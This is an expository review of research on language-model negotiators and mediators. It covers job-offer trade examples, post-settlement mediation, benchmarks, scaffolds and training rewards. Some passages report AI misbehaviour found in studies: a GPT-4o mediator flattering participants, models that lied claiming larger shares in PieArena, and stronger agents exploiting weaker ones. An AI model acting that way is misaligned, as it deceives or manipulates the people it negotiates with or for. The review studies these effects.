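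The comparison also changed more than neutrality, since the mediator had a different goal from the agents and couldn't learn by talking to them. Being unable to talk to them removes much of the reason for using a mediator. Older automated mediators, which don't use language models, work by asking questions. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes one that repeatedly asks each side about possible packages and searches for a deal on the Pareto frontier, without requiring either side to reveal its full preferences in advance.

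### Asking each side in private

Language models seem fairly good at this kind of questioning. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), 38 students prepared for a dispute between roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Each student talked privately for eight to ten minutes with either a system built on GPT-4o or a professional human mediator. The system's estimates of the students' preferences had 36% less error than the human mediators'.

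The system was also more flattering than the human mediators. In the first study, 36.6% of its messages contained affirming remarks, compared with 18.9% of theirs. Students who talked to the system rated the issues as slightly more important afterwards (up 0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who talked to a human rated them as less important (down 0.36). With groups this small, the difference may be noise. A real difference would make trading harder, because each side has to give way on something. Later changes to the prompts reduced the share of messages with affirming remarks to 16.8%.

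Bergen and Kraus studied only the preparation for a negotiation. The other two roommates were fictional, and nobody went on to negotiate, so there was no deal to score. Their results show that a model can learn one side's priorities by asking, but not that it can combine two sides' priorities into a good trade.

### Improving a deal after both sides have agreed

In 1985, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa proposed the *post-settlement settlement*, in which a neutral party steps in after two sides have negotiated a deal as usual. The neutral party talks to each side in private and then proposes a replacement. The original deal stands unless both sides accept the new one.

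*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) explains why people might be more honest at this stage. Someone buying a web domain for an urgent product launch will hide the deadline while the price is open, because the seller could use it to demand more. Once they have agreed on a price, the seller can't raise it without the buyer's consent, so the buyer can mention the deadline. The seller, who had been careful not to look eager, can now admit to wanting a quick sale too. Both sides wanted a quick sale all along but had good reason to hide it, so people can miss a compatible issue without believing that their interests are opposed.

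Keeping the salary fixed also matters. Suppose the candidate and the employer have settled on the middle option for every issue, which gives them 58 points each. Both would do better with any of the five packages worth a combined 160 points, but reopening the salary would start a new dispute over which one to choose. If the salary stays in the middle, only the 80–80 package reaches 160.

Negotiators still have some reason to bluff. A candidate who exaggerates the importance of a short notice period might persuade the mediator to propose a deal worth 84 to the candidate and 70 to the employer. The employer would probably accept, since 70 is better than 58.

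Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that a sceptic could see the second stage as just another negotiation with better fallbacks, and they cite evidence that a better fallback may even discourage disclosure. They also cite a procurement experiment that points the other way, in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer valued most. When asked before the auction, 42% of bidders recommended that location, but 94% of winning suppliers did afterwards, when the information could no longer drive down their price.

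Earlier attempts at post-settlement settlement had mixed results. Yang and Nyarko describe one program that proposed improved packages to 14 pairs with inefficient deals. Six pairs reopened the deal, and three improved it. In a later study of a web-based system, 21 of 163 such pairs ended up with a better deal. These systems relied on preferences people had stated before negotiating, and people had to bargain again to get the improvement. A language model can collect people's preferences after they have made a deal and draft the new one itself.

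### The sale of a web domain

To test this, Yang and Nyarko recruited 344 people online in January 2026 and paired them as buyers and sellers. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. Participants received $3 plus a bonus of up to $3 that depended on how good the final agreement was for them. The instructions said they weren't competing with their partner for the bonus.

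Some pairs kept the deal they had made. For the others, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately for three minutes. The model had access to the deal and the transcript but not the confidential instructions, so it relied on what people had said in the negotiation or chose to tell it. A separate step then used both interviews to write a new proposal.

Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). In nine pairs only one side accepted it, and in one pair neither did. People in the mediated group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 in the other group, a difference of 0.74 points (95% interval 0.38 to 1.11). They also considered the agreement fairer and were happier with the process.

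The proposal left the price unchanged in 73 of 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. Before the mediation, only 12 of these 75 deals contained anything besides the price, and across both groups most such additions just restated the price or who would own the domain. All 75 proposals added further terms. In 70 of them, the model specified the closing date or how the buyer would pay, and in 65 it covered the transfer of the domain and its fees.

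These are mostly standard contract terms. They can still create value, for example if the seller can easily handle a transfer that the buyer would find difficult. But the pairs had haggled over little except the price, and they may have left out the transfer because they didn't think of it rather than because they expected a conflict over it. A contract template with blanks for the closing date and fees might have helped them just as much.

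More imaginative terms were less popular. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of the 152 interviews, more often than any other topic, but only 29 people clearly wanted it. The interviewer could suggest terms, so it may have raised the topic itself in many of these interviews.

Yang and Nyarko take the high acceptance rate as evidence that the model routinely found deals that helped at least one side and hurt neither. But the payoffs weren't scored, so we know only that people preferred the new deal or saw no reason to refuse it. The instructions told them that the AI would look for "win-win improvements" and that their bonus depended on the price and the other terms, so someone could reasonably have concluded that a longer agreement would pay better.

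The higher satisfaction is also hard to attribute to the terms, because the comparison group had no interview. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that some of the effect may come from the extra attention or from receiving an offer presented as good for both sides. The mediated group rated its agreements about as clear as the comparison group did (6.21 compared with 6.17), which is surprising if people valued the added details about payment and transfer.

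### A dispute over a basketball jersey

A second study, Hale and Gratch's *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), did score the deals. It used an angry dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer thinks the wrong jersey arrived and wants a refund, while the seller thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a negative review of the other. They have to settle the refund, both reviews and whether anyone apologises.

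The sellers were 164 people, who each divided 100 points among the issues according to what they wanted. GPT-4o always played the buyer, with 57 of its 100 points on the refund. An AI mediator joined 55 of the disputes, a human mediator joined 50, and the other 59 had no mediator. GPT-5 wrote the AI mediator's messages, and a smaller version of the model decided when to intervene. The human mediators were novices recruited online, who could earn a larger bonus if the two sides achieved more of the possible joint gains.

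Both the human and AI mediators could see each side's preferences, so the study tests whether they could use that information, not discover it. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the humans. The AI's suggestions also seem to have been more specific. In one published example, it proposed that the buyer apologise in return for store credit and the removal of a review. A human mediator told the two sides only that they "will have to make some compromises".

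The evidence that this improved the deals is weaker. Hale and Gratch measured the room for trades, or *integrative potential*, by how differently the two sides had divided their points:

integrative potential = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sides' points

Integrative potential is 0 if both sides have the same priorities and rises as their priorities diverge. Joint points increased more with integrative potential under the AI mediator than under the human mediators, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). It was significant for the seller's points (*p* = 0.04) but not for the buyer's (*p* = 0.16).

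There may not have been much to trade in many of these disputes. The measure is only about 0.08 for a seller who divided the points exactly as the average seller did. The sellers' priorities weren't very stable either, since those stated before and after the dispute were only moderately correlated (0.58).

Joint points also depend on whether the parties reach a deal, because a dispute scored zero if someone walked away. This happened in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator. The AI's advantage might come partly from getting more people to settle, although these differences could be due to chance. The analysis of joint points left out the disputes without a mediator, so it can't show that the AI did better than no mediator.

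The AI did calm the sellers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average intensity of negative emotion in their messages fell from 0.24 before its interventions to 0.18 afterwards. The human mediators had no significant effect. Calmer people may find trades more easily, but Hale and Gratch didn't test whether the calming led to better deals.

### Why many mediation tests can't settle the question

Many tests of model mediators would give the same score to the 58–58 and 80–80 packages in the job offer. Both are complete agreements.

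*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as mediators in 40 scenarios based on real conflicts, each under 15 conditions. Every simulated party had private weights for how much it cared about each topic. A researcher could use these weights to look for missed trades, but *SoCRATES* used another model to judge how far the parties agreed on each topic. The best mediator closed 34.4% of the gap between the agreement reached without a mediator and full agreement. This shows that model mediators often fail to settle disputes, but not whether they miss trades, because a pair that compromised on everything could still get full marks.

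In *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a model also judges agreement, including the parties' tone and whether they share goals. The simulated parties rank the options within each topic. These rankings can reveal a compatible issue, but they don't show how much one topic matters compared with another, which someone needs to know to judge a trade.

Legal mediation tests have other aims. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated the mediation of 330 Chinese civil disputes. They measured how often the parties accepted the solution, how satisfied they were, how much they agreed and how likely they were to go to court. They also checked whether the mediator had identified the points of contention and cited the right law. These measures suit legal mediation, but a legally sound solution can still miss a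 trade that would benefit both parties.

A high settlement rate can hide poor mediation. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProMediConv*, built a test from 972 published cases and found that some mediators reached superficial agreements without dealing with everyone's claims. In one example, the mediator that did this finished in fewer turns and so looked more efficient. They therefore also measure how much each party's attitude changes during the talks, which exposed the problem in that example. This helps, but it wouldn't reveal a missed trade if both parties left in a better mood.

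### A shared statement is not a trade

One of the best-known AI mediators, the Habermas Machine (Tessler and colleagues, 2024), looks for common ground on social and political questions. Bergen and Kraus say it generates possible group statements and ranks them by each person's predicted preferences. Yang and Nyarko note that participants preferred its statements to those of a human mediator.

A consensus statement has to be one that everyone can endorse. The candidate and the employer might both endorse a statement that flexible work is valuable and that the firm needs time to replace people who leave, but they would still have no agreement on remote days or notice. In a trade, by contrast, each side accepts something it dislikes. The candidate wouldn't endorse the longest notice period and the employer wouldn't endorse the maximum number of remote days, but both would accept the two together.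 A mediator that looked for common ground on each issue separately would probably arrive at a middle value for both.

The success of the Habermas Machine is therefore little evidence that a model can find trades. Its method could in principle be adapted to find them by generating complete packages instead of statements and predicting how much each side would value each package. The system would then need to know how strongly people care about each issue, as well as which wording they like.

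### Do model mediators split the difference?

A mediator that understands both sides could still propose splitting every issue down the middle because it looks fair. None of these studies measures how often model mediators do this when a better trade is available.

The jersey dispute shows why such a count would need care. In one published message, the AI mediator suggested a partial refund as an option. By Hale and Gratch's figures, a full refund is worth 57 points to the buyer, and avoiding one is worth 38.9 to the average seller. A partial refund therefore yields about 9 fewer joint points than a full one, but a mediator may have good reasons to propose it, since it gives the seller a larger share and may be easier to accept.

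The job offer would be a cleaner test. A researcher could give a model both payoff tables and ask it to propose one package. Fairness would not justify choosing the middle option on every issue, because the 80–80 package is just as even and better for both sides. The researcher could then replace the tables with private interviews to test whether the model can discover the trade itself. The start date would be especially revealing, because proposing the middle date would deny both sides the early start they want.

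## What prompts, scaffolds and training change

A developer who wants a bargaining agent to find more joint value can rewrite its instructions, add program steps around it or train it further. Psychologists have spent decades trying to reduce fixed-pie thinking in people, and developers can copy some of what worked.

### What helps people

The small gap between novices and experienced negotiators in Warsitzka's thesis suggests that practice alone teaches little. Feedback on the other side's interests should teach more. In the job offer, a candidate who saw the employer's table afterwards would learn that the employer cared little about remote days and wanted an early start.

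A language model normally carries nothing over from one negotiation to the next, so somebody has to put the lessons into its prompt. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts to do this. Fu and colleagues (2023) had a critic pick out strong transcripts from a model's practice games and gave them to the model as worked examples, which got it better prices. Oh and colleagues (2025) added feedback based on payoffs, which helped models anticipate the other side. The worked examples came from haggling over a single item, so they didn't include any trades of one issue for another.

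Accountability has had mixed effects on people. In *Unfixing the fixed-pie*, De Dreu and colleagues told some negotiators that they would have to answer for how they negotiated. These negotiators gave up more of their fixed-pie belief and reached deals with higher joint gains. But in Thompson's experiments, accountability made partisan observers less accurate. A developer could easily tell a model that it must justify its deal to its user, but a model has no reputation to protect, so there is little reason to assume the instruction would work as it does on people.

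The human remedy with the clearest mechanism is the *multi-issue offer*, which proposes terms on several issues at once. Suppose the candidate offers the employer a choice of three packages, all with the longest notice period and an early start:

| Package | Candidate | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Middle salary, all the remote days | 80 | 80 |
| Salary one step higher, remote days one step lower | 80 | 74 |
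| Top salary, middle level of remote days | 80 | 68 |

The candidate doesn't care which one the employer picks, and the employer will pick the first. They get the best deal even if the candidate didn't know what the employer wanted. The choice also shows that the employer minds remote days less than salary. An offer on salary alone would show only that the employer prefers to pay less.

A meta-analysis in *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021) found that frequent multi-issue offers predicted joint gains even after controlling for how much information people shared openly. In a second study, senior managers who distrusted the other side made more of these offers, which led to better insight and higher joint gains when the managers also thought about the package as a whole. A third study tested experimentally whether low trust leads to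 joint gains through multi-issue offers.

That experiment is better evidence that distrust leads people to bundle issues than that bundling causes the gains, since someone who has already spotted a trade will naturally propose a package. In older experiments that Yao and colleagues review, people who had to make multi-issue offers did better than people who had to settle one issue at a time. When researchers only counted the multi-issue offers people chose to make, the relationship with joint gains was positive in one study, negative in another and absent in a third.

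Many language model experiments already include the remedy of making multi-issue offers. Li and colleagues required a complete package on every turn, and their models still lost about a fifth of the joint value. These offers are evidently not enough if neither side compares them and draws conclusions from the differences.

### What instructions alone can do

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then held 180,098 negotiations. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and each prompt began by telling the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation. Differences between the agents should therefore come mostly from what people wrote.

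In the final round, 197 agents negotiated with one another, in both roles, over an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a used chair. The two contracts covered several issues and left room for trades. GPT-4.5 rated every prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs) and on dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests). One of the researchers rated a fifth of the prompts as a check, and the two sets agreed well.

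A prompt could score high on both warmth and dominance. "Therapist 2.0" scored 95 and 85, respectively, because it told the agent to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to get more out of the deal.

The next table shows the change associated with a score 50 points higher, calculated from the published regressions. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| 50 more points of | Joint points, all talks | Joint points, completed deals | Own points, completed deals |
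|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, employment | +338 | +3* | −33 |
| Warmth, rental | +522 | −7* | −90 |
| Dominance, employment | −26* | −7 | +28 |
| Dominance, rental | −96* | −17 | +10* |

Warm agents created more value overall because they reached more deals. Their completed deals had no higher joint value than other agents' deals, and their own share was slightly smaller. Dominance lowered the joint value of completed deals by a fraction of a percent. In the chair negotiation, where price was the only issue, an agent with 50 more points of dominance gained about $4 more of the $80 surplus per completed deal.

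Vaccaro and colleagues also write that dominance increases the risk of failed talks, but their main regressions show no clear effect of dominance on the agreement rate in any exercise.

The competition's measure of value created mostly reflects how often agents agreed. A failed contract negotiation counted as 500 points for each side. Completed employment deals averaged about 4,290 joint points, judging by the regression, and 69% of talks ended in a deal. Those numbers alone imply an average of about 3,270, and the reported average is 3,267. (The regression lists more completed deals than the agreement rate implies, so its exact coefficients deserve some caution.)

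The value of completed employment deals also typically varied by only about 2% of the average, so either nearly all the agents who settled found the available trades or nearly all missed the same ones. The competition is therefore good evidence that instructions affect whether agents settle, but weak evidence about fixed-pie thinking.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that the overall winner was an agent called NegoMate. Its prompt required a long private preparation covering its goals, the importance of each item, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities. NegoMate earned the most points in the contract negotiations and came third in value created. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a single prompt and an agent can rank high on value created simply by almost always reaching a deal.

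The competition also shows how feedback can mislead. Between the rounds, participants saw how their agents had done in a negotiation over the price of a table. The 157 people who entered both rounds made their second prompts less warm and more dominant on average, although warmer agents had claimed more value in the first round. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that competitive pressure caused the change. Because the table negotiation involved only price, participants could learn from the ranking who had won, but not how to make trades across issues.

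### A required concession and demand

Being warm is different from trading, so Cosentino and colleagues tried a more direct instruction in their car negotiations. Before each offer, the agent had to name a term it would concede and a term it wanted in return, then write out the exchange. They tested this template on agents that knew the other side's priorities and on agents that didn't.

The template could work well in the job offer. If the two sides start from the middle of every issue and the employer trades one step of remote work for one step of notice, each side's score rises from 58 points to 64. Another such exchange raises each score to 70.

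In the car negotiations, individual turns looked more strategic with the template, but the deals didn't improve. Among informed agents, the average distance to the Pareto frontier was 0.053 without the template and 0.058 with it. Failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, though that rise could be chance if each condition had 100 negotiations, as in the information experiment.

One weakness of the template is that it requires a trade but doesn't ensure that the trade is a good one. An employer who gives remote days and asks for a lower salary has followed it. If the candidate accepts one step of each, the employer moves from 58 to 64 points and the candidate stays at 58, so the pair gains 6 points instead of the 12 it would get by trading for notice. The other side can also accept the concession and refuse the demand. The agent then has to propose a new exchange on its next turn, and it may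 keep asking for something when it should accept.

The template is even less suited to a compatible issue, such as an early start that both sides want, because neither side has to concede it or demand anything for it. An agent that must fill in both halves of an exchange might present the early start as a concession, as someone who had made the incompatibility error would.

### Tracking the talks and planning the next offer

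A more elaborate scaffold worked better. In their business-school exercises, Zhu and colleagues added two steps before each message and hid the results of those steps from the other model.

The first step, *state tracking*, gives the model its role, the conversation so far and its previous notes. The model updates a record of both sides' latest offers and the best complete package the other side has proposed. It also notes where the other side has conceded or resisted, and what conditions it has attached. From this, it rates how much the other side cares about each issue as high, medium or low, and marks each rating as stated by the other side or as a hypothesis. The instructions forbid invented facts and tell the model to write "not yet" where it has no information.

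*Strategic planning* then uses this record to set a goal for the round, list plausible trades, choose tactics and draft a package to propose. Its instructions tell the model to trade away issues that matter little to it but a lot to the other side. They also tell it to change tactics if the last round achieved nothing, to resist when the other side retreats from an earlier offer, and to accept a deal that meets its criteria.

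In the job offer, suppose the employer has twice refused a shorter notice period but added a remote day without being asked. The candidate's record would list notice as a high priority for the employer and remote days as a low one, both as hypotheses. The candidate would then plan to offer the longest notice period in exchange for all the remote days. If the employer has mentioned wanting someone soon, an early start would appear in both sides' rows, and the model could detect that they agree.

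The table shows results from SnyderMed, the consulting-job exercise in which each model negotiated against a copy of itself 20 times. It includes the six models that improved significantly, plus GPT-5. The last column counts runs without a verified deal as zero.

| Model | Share of maximum surplus, without and with scaffold | Verified deals, without and with | Share if other runs count as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
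| Grok 3 | 0.854, 0.962 | 19, 15 | 0.81, 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800, 0.903 | 19, 20 | 0.76, 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754, 0.860 | 20, 12 | 0.75, 0.52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.842, 0.934 | 18, 18 | 0.76, 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805, 0.895 | 18, 16 | 0.72, 0.72 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.814, 0.891 | 16, 16 | 0.65, 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.960, 0.970 | 19, 19 | 0.91, 0.92 |

The scaffold helped Claude Opus 4.5 most clearly. Its copies recovered about half of the surplus they had been missing, and all 20 runs ended in a verified deal. GPT-5 had almost no room to improve.

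Grok 3's result is harder to judge because its completed deals became excellent, but four fewer runs produced a deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed eight fewer deals. Scoring a run as zero is harsh if the two copies agreed on a deal and only recorded its terms differently, but failing to record a deal correctly is also a problem for the user.

The scaffold also made some models worse at arithmetic. In other multi-issue exercises, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported its own payoff correctly 80.0% of the time without the scaffold and 56.8% with it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the extra text overloads weaker models. A simple remedy would be to have a program calculate the payoffs.

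Zhu and colleagues compared 12 models with no scaffold, with state tracking alone, and with both state tracking and planning to separate the effects of the two steps. State tracking alone significantly improved performance in three models, and both steps together did so in six. Planning therefore seems to add something, but the number of significant results is a crude measure of how much, because a small additional gain can move a model past the significance threshold. The comparison didn't test planning alone, so it can't show whether planning would work without state tracking.

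### Why the scaffold did better than the template

The most plausible explanation is that the scaffold helps a model accumulate evidence. A single refusal to shorten the notice period is weak evidence of the other party's priorities, but three refusals alongside easy concessions on remote days are strong evidence. With the template, the agent proposes one exchange at a time and doesn't have to remember what happened to the last one. The scaffold also specifies which exchanges to look for, while any concession paired with any demand satisfies the template.

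This explanation fits Yao and colleagues' finding that multi-issue offers helped people most when they considered whole packages together. The tracking step makes packages easier to compare by putting both sides' offers next to each other.

But the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle the matter. The car agents negotiated ten terms with randomly drawn preferences, while SnyderMed has six terms with fairly predictable preferences. The models also differed, and the informed car agents already came close to the frontier without the template, which left them less room for improvement than Claude Opus 4.5 had. The studies also scored results differently, one by distance to the frontier and the other by share of the surplus. Running both methods on the same task with the same model would be a much better comparison.

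The extra structure may have made agreement less likely in both experiments. Across all 13 models in SnyderMed, verified deals fell from 240 of 260 runs to 222 with the scaffold, a drop of about seven percentage points. Failed talks rose by a similar amount with the template. An agent with a plan may be less willing to settle, even though the scaffold tells it when to accept.

The scaffold could also help show what models believe. Every round, it produces a written estimate of the other side's priorities, which researchers could score against the real payoff table. If those estimates became more accurate as the deals improved, the scaffold would be correcting a mistaken belief. If they were already accurate in the first rounds, the gain would have to come from planning or better use of what the model knew.

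### What different rewards teach

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, while prompts and scaffolds leave them unchanged. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example negotiations. In *reinforcement learning*, the model negotiates, a program scores the result, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The opposing negotiator can be a fixed model or, in *self-play*, a copy of the model being trained.

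Bergemann and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization, which runs the same scenario several times and compares each run's reward with the group average. It makes behaviour from above-average runs more likely and behaviour from below-average runs less likely, so what the model learns depends heavily on what the program rewards.

Suppose a model plays the candidate in the job offer and four runs end in the deals below. Each side has a walk-away value of 40. The "product of gains" is the two sides' points above that value, multiplied together. The number in brackets is the difference from the group's average, which determines whether training encourages the run.

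| Deal (candidate–employer) | Own payoff | Joint value | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle level on everything (58–58) | 58 (−27.5) | 116 (−31.5) | 324 (−617) |
| Full trade, early start, middle salary (80–80) | 80 (−5.5) | 160 (+12.5) | 1,600 (+659) |
| Full trade, early start, top salary (100–60) | 100 (+14.5) | 160 (+12.5) | 1,200 (+259) |
| As above, but notice one step shorter (104–50) | 104 (+18.5) | 154 (+6.5) | 640 (−301) |

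If the reward is the candidate's own payoff, training discourages the 80–80 deal, even though it has the highest possible joint value. It most strongly encourages the last deal, in which the candidate gains 4 points and the employer loses 10. A model trained on this reward can still learn to trade, because a stubborn employer will accept a high salary only if it gets something back. But against an employer who gives way easily, the model can earn more by making demands than by learning what the employer wants.

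Rewarding joint value encourages both 160-point deals equally. It would also give the maximum reward to a deal worth 60 points to the candidate and 100 to the employer, so a candidate would have reason to worry about an agent trained this way. Like any measure of joint value, the reward also depends on how each side's points are scaled.

The product of gains favours the 80–80 deal and avoids both problems. Multiplying one side's numbers by a constant multiplies every product by that constant, so the ranking of deals stays the same. But the trainer needs to know both sides' walk-away values, and a user may reasonably want an agent that gets more than an even share.

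All three rewards favour an early start, other things being equal, because both sides gain from it. In principle, this should make the incompatibility error easier to train away than the fixed-sum error, because a candidate who asks for an early start immediately gets a higher reward and the employer has no reason to resist.

However, none of the rewards depends on what the model believes. If employers had the same priorities in every training scenario, a model could earn a high reward by always offering a long notice period, without learning to ask what the employer wants. Varying the payoff tables would make that shortcut less useful.

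### Training so far

In their own experiments, Bergemann and colleagues trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, to bargain only over the price of a single item. The models first learned to imitate synthetic negotiations, then used reinforcement learning to practise against a fixed frontier model.

Imitation roughly doubled the share of the surplus the models captured, but they reached fewer deals. Reinforcement learning brought the number of deals back up but undid some of the gain in surplus. Bergemann and colleagues trace this to a reward that didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a deal worse than no deal. They suggest penalties for loss-making deals, more varied opponents and a reward that teaches the model to respect its price limit before it tries to maximise surplus.

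These results show that training can change how a model bargains, but not that it can reduce fixed-pie thinking, because the pie really is fixed when price is the only issue. Training on many such tasks could even strengthen a model's habit of treating every negotiation as fixed-pie, although the experiment didn't test whether the trained models would do this when negotiating a job offer.

In the paper's tournament, five frontier models held 15,000 price negotiations, and the best one opened aggressively and then conceded in measured steps. That approach is sensible when price is the only issue. The risk is that, when applied separately to remote days, notice period and start date, it leads towards a middle position on each.

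Cosentino and colleagues cite work by Liao and colleagues (2024) in which self-play substantially improved language models in a negotiation game where the total was not fixed. Bergemann and colleagues describe an earlier system by Chang (2020) that learned to bargain over several issues through self-play, although it did not use language. Both results suggest that a model can learn from outcomes to reach better multi-issue deals. To show that such training reduces fixed-pie thinking, a researcher would also have to test the model's beliefs on unseen payoff tables before and after training.

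### Remedies that still need a test

Li and colleagues' projection result suggests having the model guess the other side's priorities before it sees its own payoff table. At the start of a negotiation, this guess would rest on little more than stereotypes about employers or car buyers. A better version would use a separate copy of the model that reads the conversation but never receives the table. This copy would pass its estimate to the negotiating copy, which still needs the table to judge offers.

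The separate reader can't directly project preferences it was never given. It could still infer them from its own side's messages, and the negotiator could ignore the reader's estimate. This remedy also addresses only the fixed-sum error, because projection doesn't explain the incompatibility error.

To address that error, the scaffold could include a column for the direction of each preference, with "same as ours" as one possible entry and "unknown" as the default. The agent would have to ask about any issue marked "unknown" before conceding on it. In the job offer, one question about when the employer needs someone to start could gain the pair 20 points.

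A developer could also let a program generate the packages. Using only the candidate's table, the program could list packages worth 80 points to the candidate, and the model could offer several that differ as much as possible. People can reach a good trade this way without any insight into the other side, and the model would not have to do the arithmetic. The employer would still have to compare the packages properly and answer honestly. An employer who recognised the method might reject them all, hoping the next set would be worth only 70 points to the candidate.

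## What follows when many agents bargain with one another

When agents bargain with one another, an owner may never find out that their agent is losing value, and so may not know to add a scaffold or switch to another model. Suppose the candidate's agent and the employer's agent settle on the middle level of every issue. Each owner gets a contract worth 58 points, well above the 40 from walking away, and a polite transcript in which both sides made concessions. The candidate can see from their own table that better packages exist, but not that the employer would have accepted any of them.

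### What an operator would have to log

Anyone with both payoff tables could quickly see that 86 of the 625 packages would have left both sides better off than the 58–58 deal. But a company that runs a marketplace for agents may have only the messages and the contract, neither of which contains the payoffs.

To detect the loss, the operator would have to record each owner's payoffs and walk-away value before the talks. The operator would also need the final terms and a list of every term that was open to negotiation, including those nobody raised. A program could then search for packages that both owners would have preferred. To learn why the agents missed them, the operator would also have to record the sequence of offers and ask each agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, what the other side wanted. In a market with several buyers and sellers, the operator would also need the payoffs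 of agents who never met, because some of them might have been better partners.

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) checked 30 negotiations and found that their program had recorded two agreements as failures. They had the full transcripts, but their logger hadn't saved which payoffs the agents had received, so they couldn't calculate how much value the two deals had created.

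An operator with both tables would know what each side wants to hide from the other, as a confidential mediator does, and some owners would refuse to share that much. A less intrusive check would be to sample completed deals and privately ask both owners in each deal whether they would prefer any of three alternative packages. If both chose the same alternative, their agents had missed a better deal.

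A trial that Anthropic ran in December 2025 suggests that owners are unlikely to notice such losses on their own. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes a week-long classifieds market in which 69 employees each received $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and at what price, and Claude agents then did all the haggling. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants liked the service and said they would pay for something similar.

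Anthropic also ran other versions of the market without telling the participants. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, two of the four versions randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus closed about two more deals on average, and Opus sold identical items for $3.64 more. The Decoder reports that people with the weaker agent didn't realize they were losing out.

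The higher price only moved money from buyers to sellers. The extra deals are more relevant to joint value, because a voluntary sale should leave both sides better off. But an Opus agent may have reached a buyer before a Haiku agent did, in which case the market as a whole lost little. Comparing the total number of deals in the all-Opus and mixed markets would help show whether the Haiku agents missed deals that no other agent made.

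### Which agents owners would choose

Since owners see only their own payoffs, they will probably choose agents by those payoffs. This could favour agents that claim value over agents that create it.

Suppose an owner can choose between two kinds of agent to negotiate the job offer. A "trader" looks for exchanges and proposes an even split. A "claimer" demands a lot and concedes late. The table shows what the owner might earn with each. The numbers are invented, but each corresponds to a possible package.

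| Owner's agent | Points against a trader | Points against a claimer |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | 80 | 50 |
| Claimer | 104 | 58 |

The owner earns more with a claimer, whatever the other side uses. But if everyone switches to claimers, each side gets 58 points and the joint value falls from 160 to 116.

The result changes somewhat if claimers never reach a deal with each other. Each then gets only its walk-away value of 40, so a trader does better against a claimer than another claimer would. The market would settle at about 71% claimers, where both kinds of agent earn the same and no owner gains by switching. The joint value would still average only about 118.

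Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, studied real models in this way. Their agents negotiated over how to divide items that each side valued differently. The researchers treated the choice of agent as a game, estimated its payoffs and looked for equilibria, where no owner would gain by switching agents. They compared nine language model variants with simple rule-based bargainers and with agents trained by reinforcement learning. They then measured the agents' joint welfare, how much an owner could gain by switching agents, and whether either side would have preferred the other's items.

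OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o balanced welfare and fairness best and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. More strategic guidance in the prompt reduced blatant mistakes.

This is more encouraging than the invented table, because the agents that were hardest to exploit also did well on welfare. An owner who chose one of them for selfish reasons would not have harmed the market much compared with choosing another model. But a good ranking doesn't measure how much joint value is lost in equilibrium, which requires comparing the equilibrium with the best possible outcome, as with the 116 out of 160 points in the example. The models are also old, and newer ones may have a different balance of strengths.

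*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, was broader, covering more than 30 models and 5,000 games of up to ten agents. More capable agents increased joint efficiency but also took more from weaker agents. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current frontier models. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably improve its bargaining.

Both effects can occur in a single deal. Suppose the candidate gets a stronger agent and the result changes from 58–58 to 104–50. The joint value rises by 38 points, but the employer is 8 points worse off and so has good reason to buy a stronger agent too. If two strong agents find the full trade and split it evenly, both owners would do well once both have upgraded, but the one who upgrades last loses out until then.

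How much a weaker agent loses also depends on the kind of negotiation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that gaps in capability mattered less when agents bargained over treaties than when they divided items or decided which public projects to fund.

### Lying and the larger share

Choosing agents by their payoffs may also reward dishonesty. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues analysed 3,270 multi-issue deals between different models and used other models to judge how much each side lied and what reputation it would earn. A side's share of the surplus tended to be 3.23 percentage points larger for each unit by which its lie rate exceeded its partner's, and 22.79 points smaller for each unit of better reputation.

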